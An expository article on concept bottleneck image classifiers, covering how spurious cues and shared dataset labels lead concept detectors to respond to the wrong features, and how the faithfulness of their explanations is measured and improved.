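# Spurious cues in concept-based models and the faithfulness of their explanations

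## Concept-based models and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

A concept-based model is a classifier that first scores its input on a list of *concepts*, which are attributes people have names for, and then computes its answer from these *concept scores*. Given a photograph of a bird, it might score "black wing" high and "red belly" low, and use these and its other scores to arrive at "crow". Researchers build models this way because the scores look like reasons for the answer. A user who asks why the answer was "crow" can see that "black wing" scored high, and a user who disagrees with that score can change it. But the design does not guarantee that the "black wing" score has much to do with the bird's wings.

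The usual design is the *concept bottleneck model* (CBM). Systems of this kind recognised faces and animals as early as 2009, then lost ground to neural networks trained end to end. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name and a systematic treatment. A CBM has two parts. The *concept detector*, g, turns an input x into a vector of k concept scores, ĉ = g(x). The *label head*, f, turns those scores into a prediction, so that the whole model is the composition

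ŷ = f(g(x)).

Because f receives only ĉ, anything in the image can affect the answer only through the k scores. *Concept accuracy* is how often g predicts the concepts correctly, and *task accuracy* is how often f(g(x)) predicts the label correctly.

### The knee and bird datasets

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. One uses knee x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which follows patients who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, and each observation covers one knee at one visit. The label is the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a radiologist's rating of severity, here on a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts describe features that radiologists use to assign the grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space at particular places in the knee. Two knees with the same grade can have different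 concept labels. The original study did not assess most of these features in participants who never reached a threshold grade in either knee, and the dataset records the unassessed features as absent.

The bird task uses Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one crowdworker who was not a birding expert marked 312 attributes. The marks are noisy, since one worker may call a belly red where another calls it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are marked "black wings", every crow gets that label. They kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote. As *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out, all images of a species then share identical concept labels, and the vote introduces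 artifacts of its own. For example, a crow whose wings are out of view is still labelled black-winged. A detector that recognises the species by any means could therefore get every attribute right without using the wing.

### Training the two parts

There are three standard ways to fit g and f. L_C is the loss between a predicted concept and the true one, and L_Y is the loss between the predicted and true labels.

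*Independent* training fits the detector and the head separately. The detector learns to predict concepts from images, and the head learns to predict labels from the true concepts c, minimising Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ). The head receives the detector's imperfect scores only at test time.

*Sequential* training fits the detector in the same way, then fits the head on the detector's outputs by minimising Σᵢ L_Y(f(ĝ(xᵢ)), yᵢ). The head can therefore adapt to the detector's systematic errors.

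*Joint* training fits both parts at once by minimising

Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ].

The weight λ sets how heavily a concept error counts relative to a label error. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with no concept supervision, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential model. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the knees and λ = 0.01 for the birds. In each case, they chose the value that gave the highest task accuracy among models that kept concept accuracy high. Their results follow, measured by root mean square error (RMSE) for the knees and the share of wrong answers for the birds.

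| Training | Knee label (RMSE) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird species (error) | Bird concepts (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

A standard network has no concept scores, so its concept errors come from a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted afterwards to the network's internal activations. On the knee task, the bottleneck does not reduce accuracy. On the bird task, it lowers accuracy by more than six percentage points when the detector learns from concept labels alone, but joint training recovers most of that drop. This may be partly because the label loss can reshape the concept scores until they contain more information about the species than the true concepts do, a problem known as *leakage*.

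The low concept errors for birds need some care too. Attributes that are absent outnumber those that are present by about nine to one, so a detector that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about a tenth of the time. (The bottleneck models do far better than that on the F1 score, which does not reward such a strategy: 0.92, against 0.77 for the probe.)

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that joint training gives the best task performance, independent training the best concept accuracy, and sequential training the drawbacks of both. The trade-off is less sharp in the 2020 results, where the independent and sequential detectors are the same by construction and the joint detector has the lowest concept error on birds. The loss in task accuracy from using a bottleneck can now be very small. A jointly trained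 CBM that Moreau and colleagues built to sort illustrated news articles reached 98.1%, against 98.5% for the same kind of network without a bottleneck.

### Interventions and other designs

An *intervention* replaces a predicted concept score with a chosen value and recomputes the label. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artifact of the x-ray, she can set that score to "absent" and see whether the predicted grade falls. Koh and colleagues stress that this changes a value inside the model and does not test anything about the knee. Bird models whose heads take unbounded scores have no natural "true" value to insert, so Koh and colleagues used the 5th percentile of the score's training distribution for an absent concept and the 95th for a present one.

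Several other designs loosen the original one. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives each concept two learned vectors, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent". The model estimates a probability p that the concept is present and passes the mixture p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻ to the head. To intervene, a user sets p to 1 or 0. The user sees one probability per concept, but the head receives a whole vector, so it has access to much information that the user never sees.

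A *concept activation vector* lets an analyst look for concepts in a network that wasn't trained on them. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) run two sets of images through a network, for example striped things and random pictures, and fit a linear classifier to separate the two sets of internal activations. They take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary to represent "striped". Their test, TCAV, measures the share of zebra images for which moving the activations slightly along that vector raises the network's score for "zebra". They warn that a random set of images also yields a vector.

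Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, build a full model from such vectors. A *post-hoc CBM* keeps a trained network frozen and adds a concept layer on top. Each concept score is the projection of the network's activations onto that concept's vector, and a sparse linear head predicts the label from these scores. The vectors can come from a different labelled dataset (50 pairs of images per concept sufficed in their experiments) or from a text encoder that maps the word "stripes" into the same space as the images, so the training data needs no concept annotations. When the concepts are too few for the task, a hybrid version adds a residual term computed directly from the activations, bypassing the concepts. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 classes, the original network scored 70.1%, the post-hoc CBM 52.0% and the hybrid 68.0%. The hybrid's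 sixteen-point gain over the post-hoc CBM came from the residual term, which no concept score describes, and *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) accordingly counts the residual as a loss of faithfulness to the bottleneck.

### Spurious cues

A *spurious cue* is a feature that often occurs with a concept or label in the training data but does not make it true. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of CUB photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of waterbirds in the training data appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network reached 97.3% accuracy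 on average and 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious when it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and gives the example of classifying birds by habitat, where the background would be the relevant feature. The survey separates correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between ducks and ponds, from those that sampling creates, such as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. It uses the word "shortcut" only when a model relies on a spurious correlation.

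A concept-based model can use a spurious cue to predict either a label or a concept. For example, it can use water in the image to predict the label "waterbird" or the concept "webbed feet".

### The claims inside one explanation

A *faithful* explanation reflects what actually drives the model's output, whether or not that is a good reason. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They also caution that a claim of inherent interpretability has to be verified. This matters for CBMs because their appeal rests on how they are built. When the head is linear, as in the bird models of Koh and colleagues, the output for "crow" is a constant plus a weighted sum of the concept scores, so each score's contribution can be calculated exactly. But the explanation a user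 reads refers to concepts such as "black wing", and the calculation doesn't show that a score measures the concept it is named after.

A CBM's scores and weights might support the sentence "it is a crow because its wing is black". Anyone who accepts this sentence as an account of the model's decision accepts three claims.

The *detection claim* is that the score tracks black wings, rising when the wing is black and staying low when it is not. The claim is false if the detector responds to something else, such as the beak, the background or the overall look of the species. High concept accuracy does not rule this out. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model that learned a spurious correlation can still score well on concepts if the validation data share the skew of the training data. High task accuracy is even weaker evidence. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025),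 in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, study models that reach high accuracy with low-quality concepts, which can happen even when the designer fixes the head in advance.

The *use claim* is that the head relies on the score for its information about black wings. This claim clearly fails if the score barely affects the answer, or if the answer depends mainly on a residual path. It also fails if there is leakage. For example, a reader may interpret scores of 0.83 and 0.91 as both meaning "black wing", while the head uses the small difference between them to identify the species.

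The *soundness claim* is that black wings are a good reason to answer "crow". The claim is false if the head has learned a spurious concept, even if the detector is perfect. A sound reason need not be a cause. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling does not cause arthritis but can still predict it well. A sound reason also need not be sufficient. Ravens have black wings too, and in an example from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, size separates the two species.

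An explanation is faithful when both the detection claim and the use claim hold. Soundness is a separate matter, since it concerns birds and the task and could be settled without examining the model. Definitions of faithfulness vary between papers, which makes their results hard to compare. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) calls a concept layer faithful when it minimises the expected error against the true concepts on the target task. This definition covers only the detection claim, so a model could satisfy it even if its head ignored the concept. Moreau and colleagues require accurate detection and the absence of leakage, which comes close to the usage here. *FaCT* (2025) presents a model that breaks every output down into concept contributions, but acknowledges that this does not guarantee concepts a person can interpret.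 The use claim can therefore hold even when there is no agreed concept for the detection claim to refer to.

Saying that a model gave an answer "because" of a concept is still ambiguous. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation asserts. They work with input features, but the point also applies to concepts. Let s(x) be the model's score for its answer and R the set of features an explanation names. One common criterion, comprehensiveness, measures how far the score drops when R is removed, s(x) − s(x without R), and a larger drop is better. Another, sufficiency, measures the drop when only R remains, s(x) − s(R alone), and a smaller drop is better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two criteria can rank the same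 pair of explanations in opposite orders. For a crow whose back, beak and wings are all black, deleting the "black wing" score might barely change the answer, because the other scores still support it, while "black wing" alone might be enough to keep "crow" well ahead of most species. The explanation "black wing" would then do badly on comprehensiveness and well on sufficiency, so whether the wing was "the reason" depends on which of the two the user is asking about.

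Jacovi and Goldberg suggest judging faithfulness by degree. An explanation approximates a more complicated process, so it nearly always fails on some input. They suggest asking for which models, tasks and regions of the input space an explanation is faithful enough to use. For example, a detector might track black wings well in close-up portraits but poorly in pictures of distant birds in flight. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists leakage, concepts weakly grounded in the image and unpredictable interventions among the known problems of supervised CBMs, so the degree of faithfulness is worth measuring each time.

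### When faithfulness and soundness come apart

Two hypothetical CBMs are trained on Waterbirds, and both have "water background" and "webbed feet" on their concept lists. In model A, the detector scores both concepts correctly, and the head puts nearly all its weight on "water background". In model B, the head appropriately puts its weight on "webbed feet", but the detector has learned to raise that score whenever the image contains water, because the two often appeared together in training.

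Given a photo of a mallard on a pond, both models correctly answer "waterbird". Model A's explanation is "water background, so waterbird", which is faithful, although the background is a poor reason for the answer. Model B's explanation is "webbed feet, so waterbird". Mallards do have webbed feet, and that would be a sound reason, but the explanation is unfaithful because the feet are underwater and the model based its score on the water. If the same mallard is shown on a forest floor, both models answer "landbird", since both depend on the same background pixels. If they relied only on the background, each would be right on 95% of the training images and on half of a test set that splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water.

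Comparing these models' answers would not tell them apart, but their explanations differ. Model A's explanation sounds worse but is more useful, because a reader can see the fault and remove the weight on "water background". *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) gives an early example, a classifier trained on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. The classifier then predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the image. An explanation that points to the snow accurately describes this bad classifier, whereas one that pointed to the animal's muzzle would be more reassuring but would not reveal the fault.

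This is also why Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to exclude people's judgments of quality and the correct answers. With either one, an explanation scores better for matching what the model should have done, so model B's explanation would score higher. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind she could get.

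## Concept detectors that respond to the wrong features

In the Waterbirds example, model B raised its "webbed feet" score whenever the picture contained water. Real detectors trained on the bird photographs in CUB have a similar fault, though the wrong feature is often another part of the same bird. Their concept accuracy can be above 95% despite this fault, so measuring accuracy may not reveal it.

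### Co-occurring concepts and shared labels

A detector learns from images paired with concept labels, which do not indicate the pixels they refer to. If two features always appear together, a detector can use either one and make the same errors in training. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fruit dataset with cherries but no strawberries. Every red fruit in it is also round, so the labels for "red fruit" and "circular fruit" are identical, and a detector cannot learn the difference from them.

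CUB is an extreme case because all photographs of a species share the same labels, so any clue to the species, such as head shape or habitat, predicts all 112 attributes.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* compares these species-level labels with annotators' original marks on each photograph. The two agree on about 82% of image–attribute pairs, and on about 84% when the annotator was certain. Some disagreements arise because the part is out of view and others because the vote erases variation within a species. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) mentions the mallard, whose males and females look quite different but have the same labels.

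A detector that reproduced the annotator's marks on every photograph would score about 82% against the species-level labels, yet the detectors of Koh and colleagues score almost 97%. The audit concludes that accuracies well above 82% are reachable only by inferring attributes from the species. That is slightly too strong, since annotators also made mistakes, and a detector that judged those photographs correctly would gain a few points without relying on the species. But when a bird's legs are outside the frame, a detector can only infer their colour from something else in the photograph.

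Raman and colleagues prove a more general result for concepts that are correlated but not identical. Suppose a detector knows the values of some concepts and has to guess another one, concept j, without using any pixels that show it. It has s clues. Each clue is a known concept i taking a value r that makes some value q of concept j very likely:

P(cⱼ = q | cᵢ = r) ≥ 1 − α.

Each clue also applies to a reasonable share of images, P(cᵢ = r) ≥ β. The theorem states that some predictor then has an error of at most

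P(ĉⱼ ≠ cⱼ) ≤ α + (1 − β)ˢ.

The predictor constructed in the proof goes through the clues in order and gives the answer q of the first clue that applies, or "absent" if none does. The bound's first term covers the cases where a clue applies but misleads, and the second covers the cases where no clue applies. With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and ten clues, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.05 + 0.028 = 0.078. A detector could therefore be right about a concept on 92% of images without using that concept.

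The proof relies on two assumptions that the theorem does not state. The first is that the clues apply independently of one another, since the proof multiplies together the probabilities that each clue fails to apply. The second is that a clue's error rate stays at or below α when the earlier clues have not applied. Without these assumptions the bound can fail. Suppose that the ten known concepts always appear together, in 30% of images, and that concept j is present in 95% of those images and in half of the rest. The theorem's stated conditions hold with the same α, β and s, but the ten clues give no more information than one. The detector can only guess on the other 70% of images, so the lowest possible error is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.365.

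The theorem is weakest when the known concepts are strongly correlated with each other, as they often are in real data. The theorem is not needed for CUB, because any few attributes that identify the species predict all the others without error.

### Saliency maps of bird detectors

Since accuracy doesn't show which features a detector uses, several groups have used *saliency maps*, which score each pixel's contribution to an output. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made such maps for CBMs trained on CUB. Their main method, integrated gradients, moves step by step from a baseline image, such as random noise, to the real photograph and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way.

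For "wing pattern", the saliency map covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the three saliency methods highlighted the leg. All the maps came from training images on which the models had predicted the concept correctly. The results were similar for joint and independent training. An independent detector never trains on the species label, so the shared concept labels can explain its behaviour, but the pressure from the label loss that the same researchers found in jointly trained one-concept models cannot.

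Furby and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2023 with detectors that had a concept accuracy of up to 96.85%. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output value back through the network and divides it at each layer among the neurons that produced it. The relevance again spread over most of the bird, and the eyes stood out whatever the concept. In a photograph of a Bewick's wren, "brown crown" and "pointed wings" had similar maps and almost identical scores, 0.997 and 0.998. The peak of each map was on average around 100 pixels from the annotated position of the part, in images 299 pixels wide.

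At least some of the distance between a map's peak and the correct part depends on the saliency method rather than the detector. On the same detector, the peaks from integrated gradients were about a third farther from the correct part than those from relevance propagation or plain gradients. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to studying concept bottlenecks. A map that covers the whole bird could mean that the detector uses the whole bird, or that the method spreads relevance too widely.

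Deleting part of an image tests a detector more directly than a saliency map does. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) report that a detector gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4% for an image of a bird, but the saliency map peaked on the bird's underside. When they removed the head from the image, the probability fell only to 82.7%. This is one chosen example, but the result of removing the head doesn't depend on whether the saliency map was accurate.

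### Playing cards and chest x-rays

If shared labels are the cause, better labels should fix the problem. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, using artificial images of three playing cards. The concepts are the cards present, such as "four of clubs", and the class label is the poker hand they form. Each version of the dataset has 10,000 images. The first draws cards at random from the full deck. The second balances the types of hand, so some cards appear together more often. The third copies CUB's labelling by giving each type of hand one fixed set of three cards, so every straight flush, for example, is the two, three and four of hearts.

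An evenly spread saliency map would put a third of its relevance on each card. In the first two versions, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the right card, compared with only 30% to 40% for a network trained without concept labels. In the third version, the share was low for most concepts. The two and four of hearts always appear together there, so nothing in the data distinguishes them. The four of clubs appears with different cards in two types of hand, and most of its relevance did fall on the right card.

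Concept accuracy exceeded 99.9% in all three versions and was highest, at 99.99%, in the third, where the detectors most often relied on the wrong card.

The third version also shows how a relevance share can mislead. The "five of clubs" detector placed a high share of its relevance on its own card, but the detectors for the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts also placed their relevance on the five of clubs. All three had learned the same pixels, and the first detector's share was high only because those pixels were on the card it was named after.

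The x-ray evidence is less clear. CheXpert is a collection of 224,316 chest x-rays with labels for findings such as lung opacity and pleural effusion. A program extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, and Furby and colleagues counted uncertain findings as present. They compared detectors trained on the full dataset with those trained on a version in which the x-rays share the most common combination of three, four or five findings. They checked the maps against outlines drawn by radiologists.

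The detectors trained on shared combinations highlighted much the same area of an x-ray for every finding, while the maps from those trained on the original labels differed between findings. Several of the example maps from the original labels overlap the outlines well, but the highest average share of relevance inside the outline for any finding was just under 40%. For a few findings, including lung opacity, the detectors trained on shared combinations had the higher share, probably because the one area they used for everything happened to be in the lung.

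The card results show that an ordinary CBM can learn to use the right part of an image when the labels are accurate and the concepts appear in varied enough combinations. The bottleneck design therefore does not in itself produce misplaced detectors. The x-ray results suggest that per-image labels also help on real data, but much of the relevance still falls outside the right region.

### Three measures of locality

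Raman and colleagues change the image and measure how much the concept scores move, instead of using saliency maps. They define the *local region* of concept j in an image x, written Lⱼ(x), as a smallest set of features that is enough to determine the concept. For "tail colour", it would be pixels of the tail. A detector *respects locality* if changes outside this region do not affect its score. They propose three measures, which differ in the changes they allow. Each formula below is for one image and averages over the k concepts, whose scores lie between 0 and 1.

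The *adversarial* measure searches for the most damaging change outside the region:

A(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|, over all x′ that equal x on Lⱼ(x).

A value of 1 means that every concept score can move from one extreme to the other while the relevant pixels stay fixed. Raman and colleagues call this "locality leakage", which is different from the leakage of label information into concept scores.

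The *in-distribution* measure uses only real images from the dataset. It looks for the image with the same true value of concept j whose score differs most:

I(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|, over all x′ in the dataset with c′ⱼ = cⱼ.

The *masking* measure has two parts. Let mask(x, i) be the image with the region of concept i covered, and let Sⱼ be the set of concepts whose regions do not overlap with that of j. The relevant part covers the concept itself, and the irrelevant part covers something else:

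R(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ |gⱼ(mask(x, j)) − gⱼ(x)|

U(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ (1/|Sⱼ|) Σ_{i ∈ Sⱼ} |gⱼ(mask(x, i)) − gⱼ(x)|

A good detector should have a high R and a U near zero.

The in-distribution measure detects inconsistency, so it misses a spurious cue that holds throughout the data. A detector that recognised every bird's species and looked up the attributes would give the same score to all images with the same label, and the measure would be zero. Raman and colleagues found that the measure fell as the training data included more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, it dropped to 0.06 on an artificial dataset and 0.14 on two sets of photographs. This shows that variety makes detectors more consistent, but it does not show that they use the right region.

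### Results on shapes and photographs

The artificial dataset contains one, two, four or eight positions, each with a triangle or a square. The shape in one position gives no information about the others, so a detector has no correlation to exploit. Raman and colleagues trained detectors with three to seven layers, all of which reached perfect concept accuracy. The adversarial measure was still at least 0.4 at every depth, and above 0.9 for all the seven-layer detectors.

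Depth mattered even with the number of parameters or the size of the visible area held constant, although this pattern did not hold in simple fully connected networks. Stopping training early lowered the measure but also reduced accuracy. Neither penalising large weights nor training on adversarial examples brought the measure below about 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

They also masked parts of real photographs. In CUB images, they blacked out the area around a part's annotated centre, up to a radius of 0.3 image widths, except for pixels closer to another part. They also used COCO, a set of everyday scenes whose concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. They tested the standard CBM, Concept Embedding Models (CEM), probabilistic CBMs and label-free CBMs. A *probabilistic CBM* represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors. A *label-free CBM* gets its list of concepts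 from a language model and its training scores from CLIP, a network that places images and text in the same space so that their match can be measured.

| Data | Model | Adversarial | Relevant mask | Irrelevant mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Standard CBM, 7 layers | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes | Probabilistic CBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | Standard CBM, 7 layers | – | 0.113 | 0.107 |
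| CUB | Label-free CBM | – | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | – | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | Probabilistic CBM | – | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Standard CBM, 7 layers | – | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | – | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic CBM | – | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, covering the part of the bird that an attribute describes changed the standard CBM's scores by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed them by 0.107. The second number is the stronger evidence of a problem, because it should be close to zero. The first could be small even for an ideal detector that answered "absent" whenever the part was covered. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so only the minority of scores that had been high would change.

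Raman and colleagues addressed the base rate more directly in a separate test on tails. They took only concept predictions made with at least 75% confidence and masked more and more of the area around the tail. The predictions kept most of their confidence even when the masks were large.

The newer designs have a mixed record. On the shapes, CEM and the probabilistic CBM lower the adversarial measure from 1.0 to about 0.7 and 0.6. But they react to irrelevant masks six or seven times as strongly as the standard CBM does, and almost as strongly as they react to relevant ones. On the photographs, their scores barely respond to any mask, even one that covers the concept itself. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* also reports that covering the supporting part hardly changes a CEM's scores. Raman and colleagues recommend these designs to practitioners who want better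 locality, but apart from the adversarial figures, their results give little support for that advice. The best case is the probabilistic CBM on COCO, where relevant masks have three times the effect of irrelevant ones, but both effects are tiny.

The two measures give conflicting results for the standard CBM on shapes. Masking the wrong shape changes a score by only 0.05, which suggests that the detectors rely on the right features, but the model gets the worst possible value on the adversarial measure. Whether the detectors use the right features depends on which kind of change should count.

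### Whether the altered images are realistic

The adversarial search can set any pixel outside the region to any value, producing images that no camera would. Ordinary image classifiers are also vulnerable to this kind of search. A detector might depend on the triangle in every picture it receives in practice, even if a carefully chosen pattern elsewhere in the image can reverse its score.

Raman and colleagues tried to answer this by penalising the distance between the altered image and the original. A heavier penalty lowered the measure, but they could still find lightly altered images for which it was close to 1, so the changes need not be large. Finding them still takes a search, and anyone is unlikely to come across them by accident. The shapes also have no correlations between positions, so what the detectors learned there is not a spurious cue in the usual sense. The adversarial result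 is best read as a lack of robustness. It shows that pixels outside the region can control a score, but not that they normally do.

Masks are less artificial, but a bird with a black disc over its tail still looks odd. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) made more natural test images by changing only one attribute of a bird, such as giving a blue jay a yellow crown. An image generator asked for such a bird tends to draw an ordinary blue jay, so they generated two pictures together, one of the jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown. They tied the two processes closely at the start and gradually let them separate, so that the attribute carried over. After a question-answering model and people filtered the results, 38,400 images remained, covering 33 species and 768 combinations of species and attribute.

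Human volunteers identified the new attribute 94.0% of the time. An independently trained CBM, with 96.7% concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs, detected it 40.8% of the time. The CBM also still predicted the old attribute in 48.4% of the images, although that attribute was no longer there. The best model result for the new attribute was 45.7%, from a CEM.

Bader and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 50%, which is a doubtful benchmark because a detector that tends to answer "absent" will miss new attributes and correctly drop old ones. A CBM with a separate network for each concept did this, finding 0.39% of the new attributes and never reporting a removed one. But this tendency can't explain a detector that misses the yellow crown and also reports the blue one. The simplest explanation is that the detector recognises a blue jay and returns the blue jay's attributes.

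The experiment also qualifies the case against shared labels. When Bader and colleagues trained the same kind of CBM on the original per-image labels, it dropped the old attribute more often (73.6%, up from 51.6%) but detected the new one less often (32.8%, down from 40.8%). CUB's per-image labels are noisy, and attributes still correlate with species. The dataset lacks the variety that made the playing-card experiment work, since very few blue jays have yellow crowns.

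### Correlated features as evidence

Another defence of these detectors is that correlated features are real evidence. A birder who sees a crow's head above a hedge will say that its wings are black, and will almost always be right. Raman and colleagues suggest that detectors do something similar when they predict a white tail from the colour of the chest, since the tail is hidden in some of the training photographs. A detector whose only goal is to predict the correct label should use such evidence.

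A concept score based on the wrong features can mislead someone reading an explanation. "It is a crow because its wing is black" gives the wing's color as a reason for the identification. If the model inferred the black wing from the bird's overall resemblance to a crow, the explanation is circular. A reader who takes it at face value will think the model checked the wing's color, when the wing might not be in the picture.

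*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* argues that concept detectors that respond to the wrong features also undermine user corrections, although its experiments do not include interventions. A label head trained on these detectors' scores learns to use "black wing" as general evidence about the species. A user who inspects the wing and lowers the score intends to correct one detail, but the head uses the lower score as evidence that the bird isn't a crow.

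The inference is also least reliable when an example lacks the usual attributes of its class, which is when a check would be most useful. It gives a female mallard the attributes of mallards in general. A detector that inferred bone spurs in a knee x-ray from the overall severity of the disease would be wrong about a patient with severe disease but no spurs.

A designer could accept the inference and rename the concept "belongs to a species with black wings". The score would then match its name, and the model could legitimately compute it from the head or chest. But the explanation would no longer describe the wing in this photograph, which is what users of a CBM expect to learn about.

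### Keeping a detector to the right region

Huang and colleagues set out to measure the problem across many networks and then to reduce it. Their *concept trustworthiness score* checks whether the peak of a concept's saliency map is near the right part of the bird. For each image x that contains concept c, they draw a box of 90 by 90 pixels around the peak, written r_c(x), and test whether it contains the annotated location of the part, r*_c(x). The score is the average hit rate over all C concepts:

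S = (1/C) Σ_c (1/|I_c|) Σ_{x ∈ I_c} 1{r*_c(x) ⊆ r_c(x)},

where I_c is the set of images containing the concept and 1{…} equals 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. They crop each photograph to the bird and resize it, so that small birds do not make every part look close together.

For the standard CBM, the score ranged from 11.7% to 26.2% across eight underlying networks. The network with the best species accuracy (81.5%) had the lowest score.

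Huang and colleagues suspect *average pooling*. An image network ends with a grid of feature vectors, one for each area of the picture, and a standard CBM averages the grid before it scores any concept. This mixes the head with the wing. Their alternative keeps the grid and compares every cell with 2,000 learned vectors called *prototypes*. The activation of a prototype p is its best match anywhere in the grid,

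a_p(x) = max over cells z of similarity(z, p),

and the model computes the concept scores from these activations.

This helps only if each cell still corresponds to its own area of the image, which deep networks do not guarantee. Huang and colleagues therefore add three terms to the training loss. The first keeps the similarities between cells in the last layer close to those in an early layer, where position is better preserved. The second requires the grid to flip or rotate when the image does. The third pulls the map centres of concepts together if they describe the same part and pushes them apart if they describe different parts. Training does not require part locations, but the third term requires information about which concepts share a part.

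With all three terms, the score rose to between 42.4% and 70.5%, and species accuracy was slightly higher than the standard CBM's on every network. The older and new models' scores are not quite comparable, because the older models' maps come from a general saliency method, Grad-CAM++, while the new model's come from its own prototypes. The third loss term also acts directly on the new model's maps. A deletion test gives better evidence. When Huang and colleagues blanked out the relevant regions, concept accuracy fell much further with the three terms than without them, so the concept predictions had come to depend on those regions.

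In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) build location into the concept layer without human labels. They draw a red circle around one of 49 grid positions in a training image and measure how well the circled image matches each concept's text. The circle leads CLIP to give that area more weight, so repeating this for every position gives a coarse map for each concept. They then train a layer to reproduce these maps from the features of an existing network. The model pools each map into a single score, and a sparse linear head predicts the label from the scores. A user can see where a concept was active and change its value in a single area.

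The model loses little accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, it reached 75.3%, compared with 72.0% for a label-free CBM and 74.4% for the original network with a similarly sparse head. On CUB it scored 74.4%, about the same as the label-free CBM.

Its maps also separated objects from their backgrounds well, with 76.9% of pixels correct, compared with 73.0% for the best saliency method. But the concepts in that test were whole objects, such as "an image of a goose", so the result does not show that a "black wing" score depends on the wing. In a user study, 25 people judged whether the images that most activated a concept shared that concept, but a detector that responded to species could also pass this test. The training maps come from CLIP, so they may have the same weakness. Bader and colleagues had two versions of CLIP choose among the possible values of an attribute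 on their altered birds. The models chose the new value 39.2% and 45.5% of the time, while people chose it 92.4% of the time.

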